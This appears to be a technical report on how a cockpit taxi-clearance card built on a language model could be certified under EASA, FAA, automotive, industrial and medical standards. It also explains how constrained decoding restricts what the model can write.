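NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards formal rules. It stems from the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends Europe's main aviation safety law so that new aviation rules on AI take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The card's maker would meet those requirements mostly through aviation rules, under EASA's supervision. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, splits the work into a general framework, general guidance on complying with it, and changes to the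 rules for each aviation domain.

According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Generative AI will follow later. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework to the individual domains. When Ryan reported on EASA's AI conference on 10 September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the comments on the first notice or published the second.

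Proposed Issue 03 has a broader technical scope but less formal standing than an NPA. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper under the current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and Level 3. EASA doesn't mention language models in its announcement.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says that EASA's draft admits off-the-shelf models, including large language models, "under strict criticality limits" and with careful performance evaluation. The essay covers only the draft's foreword and introduction and doesn't specify the limits, so this claim needs checking against EASA's own text. For the taxi card, a limit at minor failure conditions would exclude a purchased model from the clearance, while a limit at major conditions might allow it.

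The essay describes two other proposals that could help an applicant. A system could run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. An applicant who demonstrated a net safety benefit could also have the assurance level lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic conditions. The card's maker doesn't yet have the evidence from service it would need to claim that the card prevents runway incursions.

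### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Learning assurance begins with the operational design domain. Werner and colleagues separate the operational domain of the whole system from the design domain of its AI component. For the taxi card, the system's operational domain includes accents and radio noise. The language model receives only text, so its design domain has to describe the resulting transcript errors, such as dropped words and confused digits.

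Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down one side and testing back up the other. EASA's W-shaped process joins two of these. For the taxi card, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. The maker derives requirements for the model from R1 to R8 and defines its design domain.
2. It collects clearances, labels the correct slots, and sets some of the data aside for verification.
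3. It fine-tunes the model and checks the result against the requirements on data that played no part in training.
4. It converts the chosen model to run on the cockpit computer.
5. It repeats the verification on that computer, then tests the complete system.

The second V is needed because conversion can change the output. For example, rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save memory could reverse a close choice between L and R.

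A purchased language model leaves a gap in the first V, because the maker can follow the process only from fine-tuning onwards.

### Five objectives applied to the taxi card

Data representativeness is the first obstacle. The maker can compare its own clearances with the design domain and record more that involve centre runways or noisy transmissions where it finds too few. It can't do the same for the base model's training text, which isn't a useful sample of taxi clearances anyway. EASA maintains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, which counts against an argument based only on the finished model's performance. A smaller model trained only on data that the maker controls would make the representativeness objective easier to meet, but would probably handle unusual phrasing less well.

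Objective LM-04 concerns generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on the examples used to build it. A simple result from learning theory shows why size is a problem. Suppose training selects one model from |H| possible models, using n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the rate on those examples by no more than

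√[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A model with one billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln |H| is about 11 billion. For 10,000 clearances and 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of about 745, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the limit down to one percentage point would take about 55 trillion clearances. Mathematicians have derived tighter limits, but the maker would have to show that one applies to its model and is low enough to be useful.

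A better approach is to fix the model first and then test it on fresh clearances. Only one model is then being considered, so |H| is 1 and ln |H| is zero. With 10,000 clearances, the limit falls to 1.2 percentage points whatever the model's size. This bound is valid but very coarse compared with an allowance of one wrong card in 400,000. It also holds only if the test clearances resemble those in service. The maker should record the test clearances itself, because a base model trained on the web may already have processed published transcripts.

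Requirements-based verification is the most promising of the five. The taxi card's slots have definite right answers, and a program can check every requirement except R7. A troubleshooting assistant that writes free text would be much harder to verify this way, since two good answers may share hardly any words. Even for the card, no finite test set can establish correctness across a very large input space, as Christensen and colleagues point out.

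EASA's objectives also call for stable and robust behaviour throughout the design domain, including edge cases, where one property reaches its limit, and corner cases, where several do. For a network that reads sensor values, engineers can add a small disturbance and check that the output barely changes. Language has no comparable measure of how small a change is. Changing "left" to "right" alters only one word but must change the card, whereas "hold short runway two seven left" and "two seven left, hold short" must produce the same card. The maker therefore needs one set of paired tests with changes that preserve the meaning and another with changes that alter it.

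For explainability, engineers and investigators need technical detail, while a pilot needs just enough to judge whether to rely on the card. A language model can write a fluent reason for choosing 27L, but the reason may not describe how the model reached its answer, because it comes from the same next-token process as the card. Showing the transcript words that supplied the runway would be more useful. Ordinary code can find them, and the crew can compare them with what they heard.

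### A network small enough to check on every input

Some neural networks avoid the problem of untested inputs. Christensen and colleagues worked with HCAS and VCAS, two open-source prototypes for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Each has a table that gives the correct advisory for every point on a grid of inputs, such as the other aircraft's range and bearing. Tables like these take up a lot of memory. One for a related system still exceeds 2 GB after heavy reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

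A small network can learn most of the table and replace it. To build a Safety Net, the researchers run the trained network on every grid point, compare its answer with the table, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks this short list of exceptions first and uses the network only if there is no entry. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes, and the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. The exceptions covered the rest, so the combined system was correct at every grid point. It used almost a thousand times less storage than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times less for VCAS.

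The guarantee applies only at the grid points, but real aircraft also fly between them. The horizontal prototype holds both aircraft's speeds constant, and the full collision-avoidance tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the prototype's. Even so, the guarantee is much stronger evidence than a low error rate on a sample.

The maker can't get the same guarantee for the taxi card's model. Twenty-word transcripts from a vocabulary of 1,000 words have 10⁶⁰ possible forms, though most would be nonsense. Checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 10⁴³ years. The maker also has no table of correct cards to compare the model's output with, so it would have to label each transcript. Mathematical proof can't yet replace these checks. According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex, an early program for proving properties of neural networks, worked on small networks, but the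 computation it needed grew exponentially with their size.

The ordinary code that turns slots into the card's text can be checked exhaustively because it has a finite set of inputs, including the 673,680 route and runway combinations counted for the fictional airport. A computer can run them all in both brief and full text. If the code passes, any wrong runway on a card must come from somewhere else, most likely the recogniser or the model.

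### The draft industry standard

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, which would give applicants a common process for certifying products that contain machine learning. The draft adopts EASA's idea of a machine-learning constituent, a defined group of hardware and software items, at least one of which contains a trained model. Developers of the rest of the aircraft can then treat this group as a unit with its own requirements and tests.

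The Air Current still listed the document as in development in a May 2026 copy of its glossary, and Christensen and colleagues also call it forthcoming. Even after publication, it would become an approval route only if the FAA or EASA accepted it as a means of compliance.

The first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each example. The taxi card's model can be frozen, and it is fine-tuned on labelled clearances. But its earlier training used unlabelled text, with the next token serving as the answer. The authority would decide whether such a model counts as supervised, and an applicant shouldn't assume that a supervised final stage is enough.

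The draft is still useful for planning. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier research that organised the evidence for a collision-avoidance Safety Net around the draft's objectives. The card's maker could organise its own evidence the same way and have less to reorganise later.

### Agreeing a method with the FAA

The FAA has not published a list of objectives comparable to EASA's. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which followed meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Designers have to develop their own and coordinate them with the FAA. The two sides commonly record such agreements in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's CRI. The FAA values the flexibility but concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market.

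The roadmap does give an applicant some idea of what the FAA will want. Existing safety rules continue to apply unless they prove inadequate, so the taxi card would still have to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and plans separate methods for each. It also favours starting with lower-risk uses. A frozen model on a card with limited authority fits this approach better than a conversational assistant that updates itself.

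If a purchased model puts 27R on the card, the card's designer is still responsible for the error. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because pilots may then expect a system to fail as a person would, or try to reason with it. R6 serves a safety purpose here, because a card with no greetings, apologies or personal pronouns is less likely to suggest that a colleague has listened to and understood the clearance.

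The FAA doesn't appear to have published a newer certification policy for AI. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, discussed using AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft. He was describing a tool for the agency's own staff, not guidance for applicants on how to certify AI on board.

### What authorities have approved so far

No aviation authority appears to have approved a language model for an operational function in an aircraft or in air traffic control. Neither Lufthansa's partnership contract with EASA nor the cockpit trials count as approval.

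The FAA's SMART platform is probably not an exception, because it seems to do forecasting and optimisation, and none of the reports cited here identifies a language model in it. It entered limited use around Washington in September 2026, and by late November it was active in all 22 centres that manage en-route traffic in the United States, according to Daleo. The head of the company that built it told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that it draws on more than 200 data sources to find efficient flight paths. Traffic managers decide whether to accept its recommendations, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

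Members of Congress have nonetheless raised a concern that people usually associate with language models. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to review SMART, fearing that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". In the same letter, they asked for an examination of the FAA's safety risk management and performance measures, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. The FAA runs the country's air traffic services as well as regulating aviation, so SMART's introduction shows little about the evidence an outside company would need to get a cockpit product approved.

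### A route for the taxi card

The maker should seek a project-specific agreement with EASA, recorded in a CRI, and present the card as a Level 1A application. It should use ARP4754B for the system, DO-178C for the ordinary code, and the learning-assurance objectives in Issue 02 for the model. It could consult NPA 2025-07 to see where the formal rules are heading. Of the options available now, this route gives the maker the most detailed objectives to negotiate from. The FAA uses harmonised severity classes, so much of the evidence could also support a later issue paper in the United States.

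DO-178C alone would leave the maker without acceptable low-level requirements for the weights. The tool route can't cover live clearances, and ARP6983/ED-324 is unfinished. The weakness of the proposed agreement is that EASA has not committed to accepting a language model at the level the card needs. The maker should find out whether EASA would accept one before paying for a large test programme. EASA encourages early, non-binding technical discussions for this purpose and suggests that applicants first describe the function, its limits, the human role, the data, the evidence and the monitoring after introduction.

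The application should also ask EASA to approve as little as possible. The model's weights would stay fixed, and a checker developed to at least level C would check the model's output before it reached the display. The first version would have the optional remark switched off, so EASA would have to judge only the slots. Before any crew relied on the card, the system would run during normal flights with its output hidden from the crew, and the maker would compare that output with the recorded clearances.

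A small model would help with the hardware as well as the evidence. One billion 16-bit weights take 2 GB, about four times the memory of the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues cite. The maker will probably need a separate computer, which adds approval work under DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware.

If EASA's final limits keep language models out of functions with major failure conditions, the maker should extract the slots with hand-written rules, as the Frankfurt researchers did, and certify the card as conventional software. These rules would recognise fewer ways of phrasing a clearance and would leave the crew without a card more often. The language model could still draft remarks and test cases on the ground, where engineers have time to check them.

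## Approval routes for cars, medical devices and industrial systems

The taxi card's maker still doesn't know whether EASA will accept a language model for a use in which an error counts as a major failure condition. Other industries face similar questions, and some of their methods could strengthen the maker's proposal. Carmakers already sell driver-assistance systems that rely on neural networks, and at least one company says its cleared medical software uses language models to talk to patients.

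### Cars

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing harm from malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

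ISO 26262 calls the last of these ratings "controllability". It describes people's chance of avoiding harm, not whether software responds properly to a setting. The standard's guidance treats an event as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Because the FAA has doubts about calculating crew errors, an aviation team can't reuse this kind of automotive argument unchanged.

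ISO 26262 has numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, but none for software. Software evidence consists of traceable requirements, reviews and tests with structural coverage, so a network's weights pose much the same difficulty as they do under DO-178C. A network can also misread a scene when nothing has malfunctioned. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. A language model that writes 27R for "two seven left" has the same kind of shortcoming.

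ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, requirements for its data, an analysis of possible causes of error, testing, monitoring in service, and an argument that connects this evidence. It sets no failure rate for the model and has no separate requirements for generative models.

UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, and must address each item in long lists of hazards and common mistakes or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. The taxi card falls outside the standard's scope because a crew steers the aircraft, but the indicators would still be useful. If the maker claims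 that old cards disappear when the controller next calls, it could count how many stay on the screen.

### Industrial control

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electronic safety systems in factories, refineries and similar plants. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that rarely operates, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead limits the probability that it fails when needed. As in aviation, these calculations leave out software errors.

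The software part of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. This entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, although engineers often read it as a ban on AI. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it documents a justification that the assessor accepts.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a more useful way to discuss AI with an assessor. It separates AI that works inside a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one, AI that can affect safety indirectly, and AI that other measures keep from affecting it at all. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

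| Class | Can engineers assure it? | Possible example from the taxi card |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards | Code that arranges the slots |
| II | Not with existing standards alone, but other suitable methods are available | A model that fills the slots |
| III | No adequate set of methods is known | A model that converses freely with the crew |

Placing slot filling in class II is a judgement, and an assessor might disagree. TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can claim compliance with it, and it does not address language models specifically. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements for AI in safety functions.

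An industrial plant can keep a language model outside the safety function. The model might suggest a new temperature setting to an operator, while a separate shutdown system stops the process at a fixed limit whatever the model writes. This works because a simple sensor can measure temperature. The taxi card has no comparable protection because no sensor on the aircraft can measure which runway the controller meant.

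### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. Under its most common route, 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device may need the De Novo route, which creates a category for it.

Much of the evidence for medical devices rests on two standards. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards, control risks and use information gathered after production, while IEC 62304 covers software from requirements to maintenance (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*). Harm depends on the patient and the setting. For example, a wrong flow rate from an infusion pump may do more harm to a sensitive patient. ISO 14971 therefore leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria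 for acceptable risk and prescribes no common failure rate.

The FDA's most useful idea for an aviation team is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effect on risk, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer then needs no new application for a change consistent with the plan, as FDA (2025) explains in a clearance letter. It must still submit one for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

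Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first predetermined change control plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and draft guidance on managing such devices throughout their life in January 2025. Most devices still have no plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, of which 12 referred to a plan.

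### A device that may contain a language model

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician enters the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the glucose targets. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software gives the next dose. The FDA found UpDoc equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients use by keypad.

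Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a medical device that uses a language model. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared software device to use patient-facing large language models. A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The public FDA documents mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Innolitics, 2026) cites 2024 press coverage saying that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but Innolitics couldn't confirm that the June announcement referred to UpDoc's December clearance. The FDA may not count a device as generative if the model only collects data, though it hasn't said so publicly.

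FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the evidence the agency accepted from UpDoc: traceable software requirements, test results, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents, and usability studies with patients and clinicians. UpDoc submitted no clinical study, although Innolitics traces the product to an earlier randomised Stanford trial of a voice-based insulin assistant.

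The design probably made this evidence easier to accept. Fixed rules calculate the dose from the clinician's plan and limit each adjustment to 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The taxi card likewise rejects any clearance outside its permitted actions.

If a patient says "one sixty" and the software records 60, the calculator will correctly apply the plan's fixed rules to the wrong number. Innolitics concludes that the greatest risk in such a design is in extracting the facts and passing them on. The same is true of the taxi card. The FDA's public documents give no error rate for spoken readings, but UpDoc may have measured one. Public summaries omit most of what an application may contain, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

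UpDoc's change plan covers default settings, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and data entry methods. Every change must pass all automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Readings imported from another source must exactly match those entered by hand. The plan doesn't mention replacing a language model or rewriting its prompts.

The taxi card's maker could propose a similar plan to EASA. It might cover changes to material that only ordinary code uses, such as a corrected taxiway map or a clearer refusal notice. Retraining should be excluded because its side effects are hard to predict.

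### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and its use in mental health devices a year later. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members worried about people's susceptibility to AI output, the difficulty of monitoring for suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use. Tone affects safety in such devices, since a warm and reassuring reply could discourage a patient in danger from seeking help.

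In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence applicants should submit. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposals in detail, though Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and had argued for some of these ideas itself.

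The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice on a cream for poison ivy is rated low risk and advice on adjusting insulin high risk, even though both only give information. An answer that tells the user what to do is just as directive if it adds "talk to your doctor".

Testing would begin with benchmarks covering up to ten elements, depending on the device. Several match requirements on the taxi card:

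| What the FDA would test | Equivalent for the taxi card |
|---|---|
| Staying within scope, without refusing too much | Refuses a runway crossing but accepts an ordinary taxi route |
| Expressing uncertainty where it exists | Shows the uncertainty notice when the runway letter is doubtful |
| Communicating clearly and without coercion | Keeps the remark calm |
| Giving reliable results across repeated runs and paraphrases | Produces the same card for "hold short two seven left" in either word order |

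None of the ten elements directly tests whether a setting changes only what it should. The taxi card's maker would have to add its own test for the switch between brief and full text.

The FDA would then want clinical confirmation, which could range from tests on past cases to a prospective study. One option is shadow deployment, which resembles the trial flights with hidden output proposed for the taxi card. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician". The median standard would be too weak for the taxi card, because a system that misheard runways as often as a typical pilot could still miss its probability target by a wide margin.

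The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a pre-launch study tests only one version on one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The argument is fair for errors that reviewers can catch and correct in time, but much weaker for runway collisions, because an error might not be detected until it has caused one.

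Many applicants will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company. Covington reports that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. The model's supplier could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on its architecture, training data and update commitments, and permit manufacturers to refer to it. A similar file at EASA could help the taxi card's maker, which doesn't fully know how the base model was trained, but the FDA concedes that suppliers have little incentive to provide such files.

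### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across industries. A provider of a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions and make the system resilient to errors and inconsistencies. The system must log events automatically so that investigators can trace what happened. The people overseeing it must be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These duties apply to a language model when a provider uses it for a high-risk purpose.

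An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties.

| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in road traffic management or the supply of electricity, gas and water | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under listed EU product laws and needs an outside conformity assessment, as many medical devices do | 2 August 2028 |
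| Cars, aircraft and trains | Through each sector's own rules |

If UpDoc went on sale in Europe, it would probably come under the August 2028 date. Neither date applies directly to the taxi card.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, criticise the Act for never stating how much risk is acceptable. They want an authority to fix a maximum failure probability and a domain of inputs. A statistical tool would then check whether the system stays below that limit. In tests on small collision-avoidance networks, the tool's estimates came within 1% of the exact probabilities. If that means one percentage point, it is far too coarse to check a limit of one wrong card in 400,000. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and give an example involving language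 models and altered spelling. Their proposal to set a limit first is still worthwhile, because a developer can't choose a sensible test size without one.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Is a numerical failure rate demanded? | May the model change after approval? | Is free text allowed? | Who checks independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | For random hardware failures only | Yes, after analysing the effects and repeating affected work | Not specifically addressed | An assessor whose required independence rises with the ASIL |
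| UL 4600 | No fixed rate; the developer justifies its own measures | Yes, with an updated safety case | Not specifically addressed | An assessor independent of the developers |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, for the safety function, but not for software errors | Yes, after analysis and renewed validation | Not specifically addressed | A separate person, department or organisation, depending on the SIL and the consequences |
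| FDA | No general rate | Yes, within a PCCP or if the change isn't significant; otherwise after a new application | No general ban; expected evidence still unsettled | FDA reviewers |
| EU AI Act | No; the provider declares the accuracy | Yes, but a substantial change needs a new assessment | No general ban | An outside body for many products; often the provider itself for uses listed in the Act |

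Assessors' independence varies more than the table shows. Even at ASIL D, the assessor may work for the carmaker if the assessor's department has separate management. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, whereas European authorities approve each vehicle type before sale. For generative medical devices, the FDA suggests that the experts who grade test answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's supplier. Innolitics notes that this would also apply if the grader were a language model. The taxi card's maker could require the same independence of the people who judge the card's remarks.

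The industries also differ in how they respond when a standard doesn't cover language models. Carmakers introduced neural networks before ISO 26262 had any guidance on them, in practice assuming this was allowed if they could defend the system's safety. In industrial control, many engineers treat AI as barred from SIL 2 upwards because of the row on fault correction in IEC 61508.

The FDA regulates a product according to its medical purpose, so a company can apply even though no guidance covers its model. Other companies stay outside FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give wellness recommendations and said it needed no prior submission. Companies have less room to do this with cockpit equipment, because they first need EASA's agreement on a method.

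## Restricting what the model can write

Restricting what a model can write reduces what its developer has to justify to an aviation authority. The developer can make the model choose from approved messages, let it fill only the slots of a template, or use constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to tokens that would break a formal grammar. Unlike a system prompt, each of these methods can rule out unwanted text.

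### Approved messages and templates

The developer can number the approved messages and have the model choose one by producing its number as a single token. Software then displays the matching text. The taxi card's two refusal notices and its list of reviewed remarks can both work this way. The model always picks something, so the list needs an entry for when no message fits.

With a template, the model chooses only the taxiways and the runway, from fixed lists. Ordinary code writes the words HOLD SHORT, so the model can't leave them out.

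*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice the model has left by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step and adding the results. Fixed text scores zero. If each of the airport's four runway designators were one token, the runway slot would score 2 bits, compared with nearly 17 bits for one unrestricted token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The model could still write 27R on the card instead of 27L.

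A slot's list of allowed values can also be too short. If the callsign slot accepted only NORFIELD 412, the aircraft's own callsign, the model would have to write it even when the controller was calling Norfield 421, and a check that relied on the slot would always find a match. The slot therefore has to accept other callsigns, and the runway slot needs a value for "not heard".

### How constrained decoding works

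A taxi clearance may name one taxiway or four, or none if the aircraft only has to stop. A formal grammar can describe all these variants in a few rules. Leaving out the callsign, and assuming that every route ends at a runway, the card's grammar might be:

```
card    →  TAXI route. HOLD SHORT runway
           | HOLD SHORT runway | HOLD POSITION
           | UNCERTAIN | NO CARD
route   →  one to four taxiways, separated by commas
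taxiway →  A | B | C | ...   (20 single letters)
runway  →  09L | 09R | 27L | 27R
```

The vertical bar means "or". UNCERTAIN and NO CARD tell the display code to show the corresponding notice. The grammar permits exactly 673,687 outputs, made up of the 673,680 combinations of route and runway, four HOLD SHORT instructions and three fixed outputs. Many developers write a schema for JSON instead, a common format that stores data in named fields, but the software treats both in much the same way:

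1. Before operation, it compiles the grammar or schema into a parser, a program that tracks how far the output has progressed through the rules.
2. At each step, it uses the parser's state to find the tokens that could come next.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1.
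5. The decoder picks a token, the parser moves forward, and the process repeats from step 2 until the model produces the end marker.

Suppose the controller says only "hold short of runway two seven left". For the first token, the model gives HOLD a probability of 0.50, TAXI 0.30 and SURE, the start of a chatty reply, 0.20. No card begins with SURE, so the software masks it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.80. HOLD rises to 0.625, and TAXI, which would be wrong here, rises to 0.375.

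According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the method works with any way of picking the next token but needs the model's probabilities at every step. A maker that runs its own frozen model has these probabilities, while a customer of an online service depends on the supplier to apply the mask.

Testing every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow, so XGrammar, a widely used engine for constrained decoding, checks most tokens in advance. For each parser position, it stores which tokens are always valid, which are always invalid and which depend on the context (*XGrammar-2*, 2026). Only the context-dependent tokens need a full check during generation.

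### Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols

A parser reads complete symbols such as HOLD or 27L, but a model's token may contain part of a symbol or span several. One model might split 27L into "27" and "L", and another into "2" and "7L". A single token might also contain the full stop after the route and the start of HOLD. The engine has to accept "2" as the start of a runway and keep track of what may complete it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in such engines.

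*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found in experiments that the mismatch can also affect the model's accuracy. A model learns from text split in particular ways, and a careless mask can force it to use an unfamiliar split. Some engines save time by inserting text themselves wherever the grammar allows only one continuation. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) notes that how an engine splits this text changes the model's later probabilities. On the taxi card, how the engine splits HOLD SHORT could therefore affect whether the model chooses L or R. The maker should split the text as in the fine-tuning examples and test the model with the engine switched on.

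*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a worse outcome, in which the mask turns a harmless formatting error into a wrong number. A model is about to write 89,000 where the format requires 89000. The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes an extra zero instead, giving 890000.

### Outputs that run out of room

An output can follow the grammar at every step and still be unusable if it reaches the length limit before it is complete. Kato and Tarashima (2026) warn in *TruncProof* that truncated or endless output can make the receiving system malfunction.

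In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) tested four engines, Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and SynCode, on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens. Across three models, 77–90% of each engine's outputs satisfied the required schema, compared with 49–87% without constraints. Raising the limit as far as 4,096 tokens hardly helped. They attribute the failures to engines that keep opening new brackets without any signal to close them. That can't explain all the failures, because at the higher limits every SynCode output from one model was complete, valid JSON, yet only 83% satisfied the schema. SynCode probably wasn't enforcing the whole schema.

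Their own remedy estimates how many tokens each partial output needs to finish and rejects any token that would leave too little room. All its outputs were valid, and they prove that it always finishes if its initial estimate fits within the limit. The method took about 4 seconds per output, against 1 to 1.6 seconds for XGrammar. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes another approach, in which the decoder always keeps one verified ending in reserve.

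The taxi card doesn't need either method because its grammar has no nesting. Its longest outputs, such as "TAXI A, B, C, D. HOLD SHORT 27L", have 31 characters. Every token adds at least one character, so a limit of 32 tokens always leaves room for the end marker.

### How masking distorts the model's choice

Suppose the controller tells Norfield 412 to taxi and cross runway 27L. The card doesn't cover crossings, so the right output is NO CARD. The model's first token is either TAXI (x), with probability 0.9, or NO (y), with probability 0.1. After TAXI, an unconstrained model would nearly always go on to write CROSS, which the grammar forbids, so the probability of a valid continuation is 0.01. After NO, that probability is 0.9.

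If the model wrote freely and software discarded every invalid output, the share of valid outputs beginning with TAXI would be:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9%

Step-by-step masking, by contrast, permits both first tokens, so the decoder still picks TAXI 90% of the time. The mask then blocks CROSS and pushes the model towards a well-formed taxi card that omits the crossing, which R4 is meant to prevent. A decoder that always takes the most probable token would pick TAXI every time.

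*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. If h is the probability that the unconstrained model would finish with a valid output, the true probability of token v after a given prefix is

P(v | prefix, valid output) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Masking ignores the differences in h between permitted tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 17 permitted five-digit binary strings, all equally likely under the model. Only one, 00000, starts with 0, but masking produces it half the time instead of one time in 17.

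Grammar-aligned decoding tries to restore the model's own probabilities among the valid outputs. Generating freely and discarding failures does this exactly, but in the crossing example it would take about ten attempts per valid output. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of attempts. In one JSON test it needed about 130 generations, compared with about 601 for a simpler rejection method. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate h from the parser's state and the next token. Averaged over their test grammars, the statistical distance from the correct distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of the distance under masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while an earlier sampling method was up to 20 times slower than masking. For the taxi card, the small model would be another trained component to assure.

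Even perfect alignment restores only the model's preferences. If the unconstrained model favours the wrong runway, so will the aligned one.

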